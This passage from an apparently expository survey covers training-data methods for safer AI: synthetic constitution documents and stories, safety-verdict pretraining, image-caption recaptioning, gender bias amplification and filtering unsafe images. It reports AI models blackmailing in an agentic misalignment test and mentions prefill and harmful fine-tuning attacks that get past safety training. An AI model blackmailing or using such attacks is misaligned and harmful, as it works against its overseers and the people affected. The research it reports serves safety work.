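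This is a much better outcome than OpenAI's, on a test that is at least as realistic. One likely reason is that the spec dealt with the motives that the test provokes. Another is that the later fine-tuning demonstrated the same principles, whereas OpenAI followed its documents with maths and code. But there is a hint of OpenAI's result here too, because as the team increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, Qwen3 trained on written-out reasoning alone caught up, and both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The documents reduce the fine-tuning data needed by about 40 to 60 times when the answers contain no reasoning. Their advantage may disappear with a large amount of reasoning training, but by that point the test was too easy to tell.

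Developers can also use the method to compare specs by experiment. Li, Wichers and colleagues started with five bare rules and wrote two expanded versions of equal length, one explaining the values behind each rule and the other adding detailed sub-rules. Both versions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with the bare rules, 12 percent with sub-rules and 2 percent with explanations.

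### Constitution documents and stories

Anthropic uses a similar approach in its products. Its spec is a *constitution*, a long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably, then gave them a little general chat training so they could hold a conversation. With a large, well-made set of both, the rate of blackmail in the agentic misalignment test, which neither the constitution nor the stories described, fell from 65 to 19 percent.

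The stories narrate the character's reasoning as well as its actions. Many show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in difficult everyday conversations. Adding about 12,000 of these to the other documents cut bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team does not know whether this emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

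Kutasov and colleagues compared formats by rewriting each set of documents as chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution's contents better and made up less than models trained on the chats. The difference was small on open-ended questions. The researchers think this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while the chats may teach them that the assistant tends to make up answers on the subject.

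Even the better models had not fully taken on the role of Claude. They answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial release, still showed a similar gap. If a model can describe Claude's values accurately without adopting them, a developer can't rely on a quiz about those values to check whether the documents worked.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had the same problem when it tried these methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Its first models could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and several attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Later versions improved on most of the safety tests and often brought gains beyond those from example chats. The team also found that repetition in synthetic documents can teach a model the wrong lesson. In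 many of the early documents, a character criticised Gemini for an action and then suddenly realised that the action was right. The team suspects this gave the model an unclear signal.

### How long the lesson lasts

After midtraining, developers train a model on a great deal of unrelated material, which can weaken what it learned from the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied compassion for animals because ordinary safety training hardly addresses it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a few thousand synthetic reports and policy papers that present concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making. They trained a second copy on about as many questions paired with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test, the first model scored 77 percent and the second scored 40 percent.

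The researchers then fine-tuned both models on general instructions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 48 and 42 percent. After 5,000, both were 52 percent, so the documents no longer gave an advantage. The original gap may also exist partly because the first model learned from about 27 times as many compassion-related tokens.

Another of their experiments bears on the hypothesis about what a model learns of "an AI". They wrote two sets of documents in favour of animal welfare. In one set, they claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other species. In the other, they didn't mention AI. The model trained on the claims about AI became noticeably more compassionate. Claims about AI systems in the training data seem to have an effect beyond that of the general values the data promotes.

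Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded, while that of Tice and colleagues lasted, because they added documents to a model that already had instruction training. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in their experiment on claims about AI, which started from a base model. The amount of text may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used 500 million in the late-training versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter models.

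The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned a compassion-trained model on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or programming. Its score on 30 English compassion questions fell from 60 percent to 36 percent after helpfulness training, but did not change significantly after programming training, when it was 65 percent. This is likely because general advice overlaps with the compassion questions and trains the model to answer them differently, while code has no such overlap.

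The effect of these documents can also persist through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning on harmlessness, and the versions trained on the constitution documents kept their lead throughout. This was an easier test than OpenAI's, because the reinforcement learning rewarded the conduct that the documents describe. In a separate study, Google DeepMind's team found that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and demonstrations together, rather than from reinforcement learning.

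### Comments inside ordinary text

Documents about AI are a small, separate part of a corpus. Two teams instead spread lessons about how an AI should behave through the rest of it. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Safety Reflection Pretraining, in which a program cuts every document into segments of about 100 words and inserts a classifier's verdict after each one. The verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and an "unsafe" verdict comes with the marker that ends a text. The model learns to predict the verdicts along with the rest of the text, so it later judges its own answers as it writes them and stops if a verdict is "unsafe".

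In support of this, the team argues that a model can work out dangerous information from harmless text. To show this, they invented a set of drugs and effects. A statement that drug B leads to heart failure counted as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. A statement that heart failure can be produced with drug B counted as dangerous, because it tells a poisoner which drug to use. The team removed all the dangerous statements and trained a small model on the rest. When an attacker supplied the first word of the reply, the model still answered 31 percent of the dangerous questions, apparently by reversing what it knew about side effects. Removing every mention of harmful effects stopped this almost entirely but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73 to 54 percent. When the training text included verdicts, the attack worked 8 percent of the time and accuracy on safe questions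 was 75 percent.

The team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text. A model trained on the verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning recognised 91 percent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 percent for a model trained on them only in fine-tuning. The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Attacks succeeded 7 percent of the time when customers fine-tuned the model on harmful examples through a service that mixed in a few of the developer's own examples and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two precautions, which nobody can enforce once the weights are public, attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time.

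Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted fuller comments. They had a language model read the first part of a document and write a few sentences about it in the first person, as an assistant with the values in a constitution the team had written. They did this for about a tenth of their documents, split equally by length between harmful and ordinary ones. The comments added only 0.55 percent to the corpus. The team trained one model with the comments from the beginning and another with the same comments only in midtraining.

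Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting users who try to trick the model into harmful answers, but early comments worked better for teaching values. The team tested values with two-option moral dilemmas that the comments had never targeted, and measured how often each model favoured the risky action. The early model favoured it less often than the late one, by about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points at 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, but the result conflicts with the finding that documents about AI can wait until the end of training. A possible explanation is that those documents described situations close to the test questions. Late training may be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar situations, but the model may need longer exposure to learn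 values that carry over to new ones.

The early model's lead on the dilemmas largely disappeared when the fine-tuning used ordinary answers instead of answers written in the same voice as the comments. Minder and colleagues also removed from the fine-tuning data every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing article, at 21 percent of its usual rate on average, while a model without the comments never did. The early model could only have learned those articles in pretraining, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a model falls back on its pretraining corpus for what fine-tuning doesn't cover. The team did not train its models with reinforcement learning, and it lists whether the values would survive that as an open problem.

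## Images and captions: what an image generator is shown and told

Each training example for an image generator consists of a picture and a caption. The loss compares the model's estimate with the picture, so the pictures determine what the model can draw. The caption is only an input, and it determines which words produce which pictures. If a dataset had 1,000 photographs of herons, all captioned "holiday photo", a model could learn from them to draw excellent herons, but a user who typed "heron" wouldn't get one. Rewriting the captions would fix this without changing the pictures.

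In *LLaDA-Image*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to separating the two parts in a full-scale model. More than 90 percent of the 220 million training samples were images without captions. In place of a caption, the generator received features that a vision-language model (a network that handles both pictures and text) had extracted from the target image. The team hid a random part of these features, so the generator had to fill in what was missing. They used captioned images only afterwards, to connect words with things the model could already draw. One reason for this order is that early training uses small images, and shrinking a picture can remove details that its caption mentions.

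The finished model scored higher than any other open model on a general test of image generation. Captions still had some influence on the early stages, because the vision-language model had already learned how text relates to pictures.

### LAION-5B and the first Stable Diffusion

The first Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a set of more than 5 billion image-text pairs that the German non-profit LAION released in March 2022. LAION found the images by searching the code of web pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. It took the captions from *alt text*, the short descriptions that web authors can attach to images for people who can't see them. The dataset contains the images' web addresses, so users have to download the images separately.

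Plenty of alt text has little to do with its picture. LAION therefore checked each pair with CLIP, a system that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images. One half of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers $u$, the other half turns a text into a list $v$, and its training brings the lists of matching pairs close together. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

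$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

LAION discarded image-caption pairs that CLIP scored below a cut-off. The contents of its public dataset therefore depended partly on CLIP's training data, which OpenAI never released. Stable Diffusion also used CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

The developers trained Stable Diffusion on successively narrower subsets. They began with the roughly 2.3 billion pairs that had English captions and a high-resolution subset. They finished with about 600 million pairs whose images had passed the automatic taste filter. This last subset also excluded small images and any that a classifier rated more than 80 percent likely to carry a watermark. An outside analysis of 12 million of the training images found that about 47 percent came from 100 web domains, including WordPress, Flickr and DeviantArt.

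In the final rounds, the developers also removed the caption from a tenth of the examples, which taught the model to estimate noise without one. When the finished system draws a picture, it makes one estimate with the prompt $c$ and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right]$$

The number $w$ is the guidance setting. A value of 1 gives the ordinary estimate, and higher values push the picture further towards what the model associates with those words.

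### Rewriting the captions

Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) give examples of LAION's captions in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*. A picture of someone on a cliff above a fjord has the caption "Www Alone Girl Wallpapers Com Nature Landscape Fjord Alone Cliff Mountain Norway". The caption for a picture of a woman with a sword is a headline about films delayed by the coronavirus, including Disney's *Mulan*.

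In 2023 the OpenAI researchers behind the image generator DALL-E 3 proposed *recaptioning*, or having a model write new captions for the training images. They argued that long, detailed descriptions worked better than short synthetic captions or the originals. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) also reported improvements from fine-tuning on synthetic captions. Some developers kept the alt text as well. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), the training program chose at random between the alt text and one of five synthetic captions. Stable Diffusion adopted synthetic captions in its third version, and the practice is now standard.

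To test recaptioning, Brack and colleagues trained copies of an early Stable Diffusion model on the same million LAION images in the same order, changing only the captions. Captions from stronger vision-language models produced pictures that matched the prompt better. But long captions also made the pictures less attractive, and short prompts then produced bland images that looked much alike. Mixing captions of random lengths gave a better balance.

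Zeng, Luo and colleagues at Princeton ran more than 300 controlled experiments on the design of image generators in *i1* (2026). They found that training on long captions makes a stronger model that does worse on short prompts, as expected, since a prompt such as "a dog" looks nothing like the paragraphs the model trained on. The usual remedy is to have a language model expand the user's prompt into a paragraph before the generator receives it.

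Microsoft's team trained *Lens* on detailed captions. It used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to caption all 800 million training images, at an average of 109 words each. The team also trained three small models on the same 130 million images, one with brief captions, one with detailed captions and one with an equal mix of the two. The model trained only on detailed captions did best.

The Lens results seem to contradict the advice to vary caption length, but the two studies used different tests and generators. The Lens team scored its three models only on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for, while Brack and colleagues also measured attractiveness and variety. Their older generator could also process only 77 tokens at a time, too few for a typical Lens caption. Long captions are probably better for a product that rewrites users' prompts, and mixed lengths for one that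 uses the prompts unchanged.

Recaptioning can also lose information, especially names. The strongest captioner that Brack and colleagues tried described the picture with the *Mulan* headline as a fierce warrior woman in a red robe. A model trained on that caption can't learn from the picture what "Mulan" refers to. To avoid this, the pipeline in *Nucleus-Image* (2026) sorts web captions by their CLIP score, keeping those that match the image well and replacing those that match badly. For scores between 0.30 and 0.65, a captioner writes a new description from both the image and the old text, so that names and context carry over.

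### From 10 billion pairs to 150 million

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Generation in the New Era* that recent progress comes increasingly from data selection, relabelling and later training, rather than from model size alone. For another Microsoft model, described in *Mage-Flow* (2026), the team gathered about 10 billion image-text pairs from open datasets and kept 1.3 billion after filtering and removing near-duplicates. It then trained the model on smaller and cleaner subsets as the resolution rose.

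| Stage | Image-text pairs | Lowest attractiveness score allowed | Watermark score must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 256 pixels a side | 1.2 billion | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| About 512 pixels a side | 600 million | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| About 1,024 pixels a side | 300 million | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 million | 6.5 | 0.05 |

As in 2022, the idea is that early training needs breadth and the last images strongly influence how the output looks. A badly lit picture of an ordinary kitchen might qualify for the first stage but not the third. The model could then learn from it what such a kitchen contains, and learn from later images to draw a prettier one.

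The Mage-Flow team also dropped images in which writing covered more than 30 percent of the area, many of which look like scanned documents. Web images rarely contain long, legible text, so the team generated images of text in many fonts, layouts and languages. It also added more pictures of rare objects and unusual combinations. A vision-language model then wrote several captions for each image. One was a short phrase, which the team used to count how often each concept appeared and to sample common ones less. The others described the objects, the layout or the photographic style, and the training program varied which of these the generator received.

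Captioning models sometimes describe things that aren't in the image, and a generator trained on such captions learns false links between words and pictures. For LLaDA-Image, Chen and colleagues had a vision-language model check each caption against its image and discard any caption that mentioned absent objects or got the image's text wrong.

Developers also train on images from other generators, which can reduce variety. For the open dataset *MONET* (2026), researchers trained six models on different mixtures of real photographs and generated images. Adding generated images made the models' pictures match their prompts better, but a measure of variety fell from 0.59 to 0.47 when all the training images were generated. Making a quarter of them real recovered much of the loss. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found a similar weakness in recent generators, which follow prompts well but produce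 a narrower or different range of pictures than real photographs cover. Detailed prompts widened the range. Chen and colleagues kept the share of real images above 70 percent throughout fine-tuning. Their model improved more slowly on standard tests at first, but they report that its pictures ended up more realistic.

### Bias amplification

Pictures of people are a hard case because prompts leave out details that the picture must show. "A photo of an engineer", for example, doesn't specify sex, age or skin colour. The model fills in these details based on its training data, and its output may be more lopsided than that data. *Bias amplification* is the gap between a group's share of the training data and its share of the output, when the output is further from an even split.

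Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For a given occupation, let $T$ be the percentage of women in the training images and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones. The amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women appeared in 25 percent of the training images of engineers but only 10 percent of the generated ones. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. The team covered 62 occupations, with four prompts for each and 500 images per prompt, and used CLIP to classify the people as male or female by appearance. The average amplification was 12.57 points.

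This is puzzling, because a model that minimises its loss should reproduce the proportions in its data. The answer lies in the captions. About 60 percent of the training captions stated a person's gender, and the prompts never did. A simplified version of the engineer data shows the effect:

| Caption | Pictures | Pictures of women | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the gender, as in "female engineer" | 500 | 200 | 40% |
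| Just "engineer" | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| All captions | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |

The prompt "engineer" has the same wording as the captions in the second row, so a model that copied its data perfectly would draw women 10 percent of the time. This would look like 15 points of amplification compared with the whole dataset, but like none compared with the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

The two rows differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics in the training data, but only 30 percent of the male ones. If 100 out of 1,000 mechanics were women, 32 women and 630 men would have captions that didn't mention gender. Women would then make up less than 5 percent of the mechanics in pictures with those captions, about half their 10 percent share of all the mechanics.

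Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts.

| Training images compared with the output | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording and no stated gender | 4.35 |

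Wording mattered in other ways too. The training captions for "president" included the heads of a business association and a basketball team, whereas the prompt mostly produced national leaders. When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this drop is automatic, since a caption that says "female" almost guarantees a picture of a woman. But even for captions that didn't state gender, amplification was only 2.05 points.

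Some amplification remained for two of the four prompts even after the researchers matched the captions as closely as they could. CLIP's text network may have added its own biases. Guidance may also have contributed, because it exaggerates whatever the model associates with a word. The averages leave out occupations whose majority gender switched between the data and the output, so they don't capture every distortion.

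### What changing the captions can do

This doesn't make the output any fairer, since a user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten, but it does change which remedy is likely to work. Suppose a developer adds 500 pictures of women to the toy dataset, all with the caption "female engineer". Women now make up half of the pictures (750 of 1,500), but still only 10 percent of those with the plain caption. In a real model, the new pictures would have some effect on the plain prompt because both prompts use the same weights, but probably much less than the 50 percent figure suggests.

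Deleting "female" and "male" from the original captions would raise the plain-caption share from 10 to 25 percent without adding any pictures. But these examples would no longer teach the model what to draw when someone asks for a female engineer. A developer could avoid that by giving each picture two captions, one with the gender and one without.

Brack and colleagues tested the effect of captions by generating 100 images for each of 150 occupations with models trained on the same pictures but different captions. The frequency of gendered terms in the captions strongly influenced the gender bias of the output. The researchers note that earlier work had found no clear correlation between bias in the training images and bias in the output, as one would expect if the wording of the captions was obscuring the relationship.

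Recaptioning has probably changed the problem since then. A captioner that works from the picture alone may write "a woman in a hard hat looks at a laptop", which mentions her gender and leaves out her job. Fewer captions then contain the word "engineer", and those that do may belong to the most stereotyped pictures, with a hard hat and blueprints. A language model that rewrites prompts may also expand "an engineer" into a paragraph about a man on a building site, which sets the engineer's gender before the image generator starts. In such a product, the language model's training data may affect this choice more than the image dataset does.

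Audits suggest that newer models haven't solved the problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined 8,000 images of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4 percent showed men. On average, the models' share of women was 20 to 46 percentage points below the share in the American workforce. Men appeared in 57.6 percent of the images even for historically female occupations. Stable Diffusion XL, from 2023, was slightly more skewed than versions 1.5 and 3 Medium. Version 3's synthetic captions may explain its lower skew, but its network was also new. A preliminary comparison found less bias in OpenAI's GPT-image-1, from 2025, for four of five occupations.

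These gaps are larger than the ones Seshadri and colleagues found, partly because they use a different baseline. A comparison with the workforce includes any bias in which pictures people put on the web, as well as any that training adds. The baseline can also determine whether a generator counts as biased. Equal numbers of male and female nurses match an even split but not the workforce, where most nurses are women.

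People's own judgements are another standard for measuring bias. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) built a website where users rate bias in generated pictures, and compared five models, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1. They found systematic gender and ethnicity bias, but established bias measures agreed only partly with the users' ratings.

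## Removing unsafe images from training sets

Developers don't want image generators to draw some pictures at all. Image collections from the web include violence, pornography and some illegal material. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported in 2023 that LAION-5B included hundreds of known images of child abuse. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version without 2,236 suspect links.

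The usual way to remove unsafe images, as with text, is to run a classifier over the dataset and drop whatever it flags. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff et al., 2026) measured how much this filtering changes the images a generator produces.

### One model, seven training sets

The team started with 7.94 million images made by generators including Flux and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, an automatic safety classifier, checked them against nine categories, such as violence, nudity, hate and weapons, and flagged 96,000, or 1.2 percent. The team then removed or repeated flagged images to vary their share, and cut the collection down to vary its size. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven training sets, with the same settings and number of steps each time.

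Each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are meant to produce unsafe images. LlavaGuard also evaluated the output.

| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 (with repeats) | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 (with repeats) | 26.4% |
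| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

Unsafe output rises with the unsafe share, but most of the rise comes early. The first 1.2 percent adds 4 percentage points, while going from 5 to 9.6 percent adds less than 1. The team fitted a curve to the seven results, with the unsafe share $p$ and the unsafe output $q$ both in percent:

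$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

At $p = 1.2$ the fraction is one half, so the share in the original collection already produces about half of the largest possible increase. Cutting the share from 10 percent to 5 would therefore achieve very little, while removing the last 1 percent would achieve much more. The curve's exact shape is uncertain because it has four adjustable numbers and only seven points to fit.

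Chance in training also affects the results. When the team trained the fully filtered model five times and generated five sets of pictures from each copy, the results ranged from 11.4 to 20.1 percent. The filtered model's average of 17.7 percent was still clearly lower than the 21.8 percent average for the model trained on the original collection.

Nearly all of the effect comes from the adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, about 1 percent of every model's output was unsafe, roughly the judge's error rate. On adversarial prompts, the unsafe share rose from 18.3 percent for the model trained on no flagged images to 29.2 percent for the model trained on the highest share of them. Friedrich and colleagues describe a 17-fold amplification in one model, from 1.2 percent of the training images to 20.6 percent of the output. That comparison is misleading for much the same reason as the one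 with engineers. The test prompts are nothing like typical training captions, and the model trained on no flagged images still produced unsafe output 16.6 percent of the time.

Filtering did not consistently lower standard scores for realism, match with the prompt or general appeal. A model three times the size produced unsafe images at almost the same rates as the original.

### Share or number

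Removing flagged images from a collection lowers both their number and their share. To find out which one matters, the team made two comparisons.

The team first kept the share of unsafe images at 1.2 percent and changed the size of the training set. Models trained on 1 million images and on the full set did not differ significantly in safety, although the smaller set had only an eighth as many unsafe images. If the number mattered, the model trained on the smaller set should have been much safer. The team then put all 96,000 unsafe images into a set of 1 million, which kept the number the same but raised the share to 9.6 percent. Unsafe output rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent, almost the same rate as for the full-size set with that share.

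This result is expected given the loss. The nurse example would also have come out the same with a million sentences in the same ratio. Deliberate attacks on text models can be an exception, since a small number of planted documents may be enough whatever their share of the training set. The model trained on the smallest image set was less safe than its share of unsafe images would predict. The team suspects that 100,000 images are too few and too alike to train a good model.

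A model trained with a higher share of unsafe images also trains on unsafe images more often, so either the share or the number of exposures could affect its output. Every run processed 256 images at each of 100,000 steps, or 25.6 million in total, counting repeats. Regardless of the size of the collection, about 310,000 of those are unsafe at a share of 1.2 percent, and about 2.5 million at 9.6 percent. To separate the two effects, the team trained another model with a share of 0.6 percent for twice as long. Doubling the exposure in this way raised unsafe output only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, while doubling the share instead added 1.6 points. This supports the share as the cause, although it rests on a single long run.

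### Why some unsafe output remains

The most surprising result in the experiment is that 16.6 percent of the model's output was still unsafe after all flagged images were removed from its training set. LlavaGuard may have missed many unsafe images, so the team had three other automatic judges check the collection and kept only images that all four passed. This removed another 14.7 percent, but 13.6 percent of the new model's output was still unsafe. Something peculiar to generated images might also have explained the result, but a model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs and other real web images did worse, at 23.1 percent.

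The most likely explanation is that the model combines harmless parts. A filter checks one whole image at a time, but a picture can be unsafe because of how it arranges ordinary things. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this kind of combination with harmless images. They trained a diffusion model on faces that varied in gender, hair colour and whether the person smiled, using only four of the eight possible combinations. The model could draw an unsmiling blond man even though the training set had none, only related combinations such as unsmiling blonde women and smiling black-haired men.

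Recombination doesn't always work. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on scenes with one to three objects and gave them the objects' positions. One model could draw up to seven objects, while another, trained on the same pictures with the positions in a different format, could draw no more than three. Farid and colleagues found that recombination became less reliable when the training labels left out some of the features. If that is right, the detailed captions that help generators follow prompts may also help them assemble content that a filter was meant to keep out.

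The evidence that this explains the remaining unsafe output is indirect. Friedrich and colleagues ruled out other causes but did not trace particular unsafe pictures back to safe ones. But the results by category fit the explanation. Sexual content and nudity depended most on the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. A model probably needs examples to draw a body accurately, whereas a picture can be hateful because of its context. Similarly, filtering text can remove knowledge but mostly can't remove tone.

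The number of flagged images in a category poorly predicted the category's effect on output. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 percent of flagged images, but raising the overall unsafe share from 0 to 9.6 percent increased output in that category by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9 percent of flagged images, and its output increased by 2.4 points.

The text encoder is another source of unsafe output. Its developers trained it earlier on a separate collection that the image filter never touched. The team retrained the generator with different encoders:

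| Text encoder | Unsafe output, no flagged images | Unsafe output, 1.2% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma (the original choice) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further to suppress unsafe concepts. Since the two have the same design, the 5-point gap between them probably comes from that extra training. Filtering the images helped by 3 to 4 points with every encoder, so a developer can combine filtering with SafeCLIP. Together, they still left almost one picture in ten unsafe on this test.

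These percentages depend on the judge. The four judges' figures for the fully filtered model with the original encoder ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 percent, but unsafe output increased by all four measures as the share rose from 0 to 5 percent. "Unsafe" here means only that a classifier flagged the picture, a much broader category than illegal content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* that filters intended to stop generators from producing child abuse images give limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it publishes them.

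### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Friedrich and colleagues also fine-tuned all seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four judges had rated safe. Unsafe output still increased. The fully filtered model's rate rose by 8.7 points, from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, while the rate of the model trained on the highest share of unsafe images rose by 5.8 points to 32.2 percent. Filtering therefore still reduced unsafe output after fine-tuning, but by 6.9 points instead of 9.8.

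In an earlier result that looks similar, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024, *Unstable Unlearning*) removed concepts from finished Stable Diffusion models and found that fine-tuning on unrelated images could bring them back. However, those models had already learned the concepts, while the fully filtered model was trained on few if any unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning simply makes the filtered model better at drawing, so more of its attempts at an unsafe picture succeed.

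The same thing may be happening across the industry. In tests of 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, unsafe output rose by about 6 points a year. Nudity stayed flat while self-harm rose, as one would expect if developers mostly filter for nudity.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered text models held up better when fine-tuned on harmless material. Ordinary articles rarely give the details of a laboratory method, but an image generator can learn about light, skin and hands from almost any good photograph.

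### Filters that removed too much

A filter can also remove images the developer wanted to keep. In 2022 OpenAI filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. It set the filter to miss as few of them as possible, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it unlearn something. The filter removed about 5 percent of the dataset, most of which didn't break any rules.

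OpenAI tested the filter by training two copies of an earlier generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images of men almost exclusively. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 percent, but that of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that web images show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased.

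OpenAI's solution was *reweighting*, which makes some of the remaining images count for more in the loss. Its example is a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If there are 100 of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain. Doubling the loss on every dog image restores the balance.

In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which groups have shrunk. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to guess whether an image $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each, and gave the image the weight

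$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If dogs make up half of the unfiltered set and a third of the filtered one, and the other images are all cats, the classifier should give a dog image a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered set and a 0.4 probability of coming from the filtered one. Dividing the first by the second gives the image a weight of 1.5. A cat image's weight is 0.75, half as much. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of broad categories.

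With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 percent of their original values. Weighting removes only the bias that the filter added, not any bias already in the dataset. It also can't restore the variety of the lost pictures, because it only repeats the ones that remain. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company loosened its broad filters for the next version and added narrower ones for the worst material. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against drawing women.

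Stable Diffusion 2 had a similar problem in November 2022. Stability AI filtered its LAION training images with a classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be pornographic, and removed those scoring above 0.1. The stricter version of LAION's own cleaned dataset uses a cut-off of 0.45, which already removes most sexual material.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter for unsafe images "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. After complaints, the company loosened the filter and fine-tuned the model on the newly filtered data. It reported better anatomy and hands in version 2.1, though that version also had more data and training.

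Users also complained that they could no longer ask for the styles of particular artists. Fortune (2022) reported that Stability AI's founder attributed this change to how version 2 encoded data, which suggests that the filter was not the cause. Version 2 had a new text encoder, trained on different data.

These cases don't necessarily contradict the finding that filtering doesn't reduce quality. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2 percent of their images in the main experiment, and their quality scores were averages over many subjects, which could hide a decline mostly in one subject, such as people.

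### Keeping unsafe knowledge in a removable part

In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) look for a way to use unsafe images without letting the finished model draw their unsafe content. Filtering out a photograph of a gun also discards its information about metal, shadows and camera angles.

Their generator has separate *branches*, or sets of weights, in the layers that connect words with parts of the picture. One branch is shared by all images, one handles permitted subjects and one handles restricted subjects. A language model splits each caption to match. In a toy experiment with handwritten digits, the team treated 0 to 4 as permitted and 5 to 9 as restricted, and only the restricted digits ever appeared in thick strokes. The caption "a thick digit 9" became "a digit 9" for the restricted branch and "a thick digit" for the shared one. The network adds the two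 branches' contributions to its working version of the picture, $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \Delta h_{\text{shared}} + \Delta h_{\text{restricted}}$$

The permitted branch supplies the second contribution for a permitted digit. After training, the team deleted the restricted branch. The model could then draw a thick 4, even though its training images included none, but it could not draw a 9.

The team also tried this on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images. It restricted 11 categories, including weapons, copyrighted characters and some harmless things chosen as a test, which together covered about 38 percent of the images. In this experiment, the permitted images used only the shared branch.

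| Training | Restricted things drawn on request | Quality score on permitted prompts |
|---|---|---|
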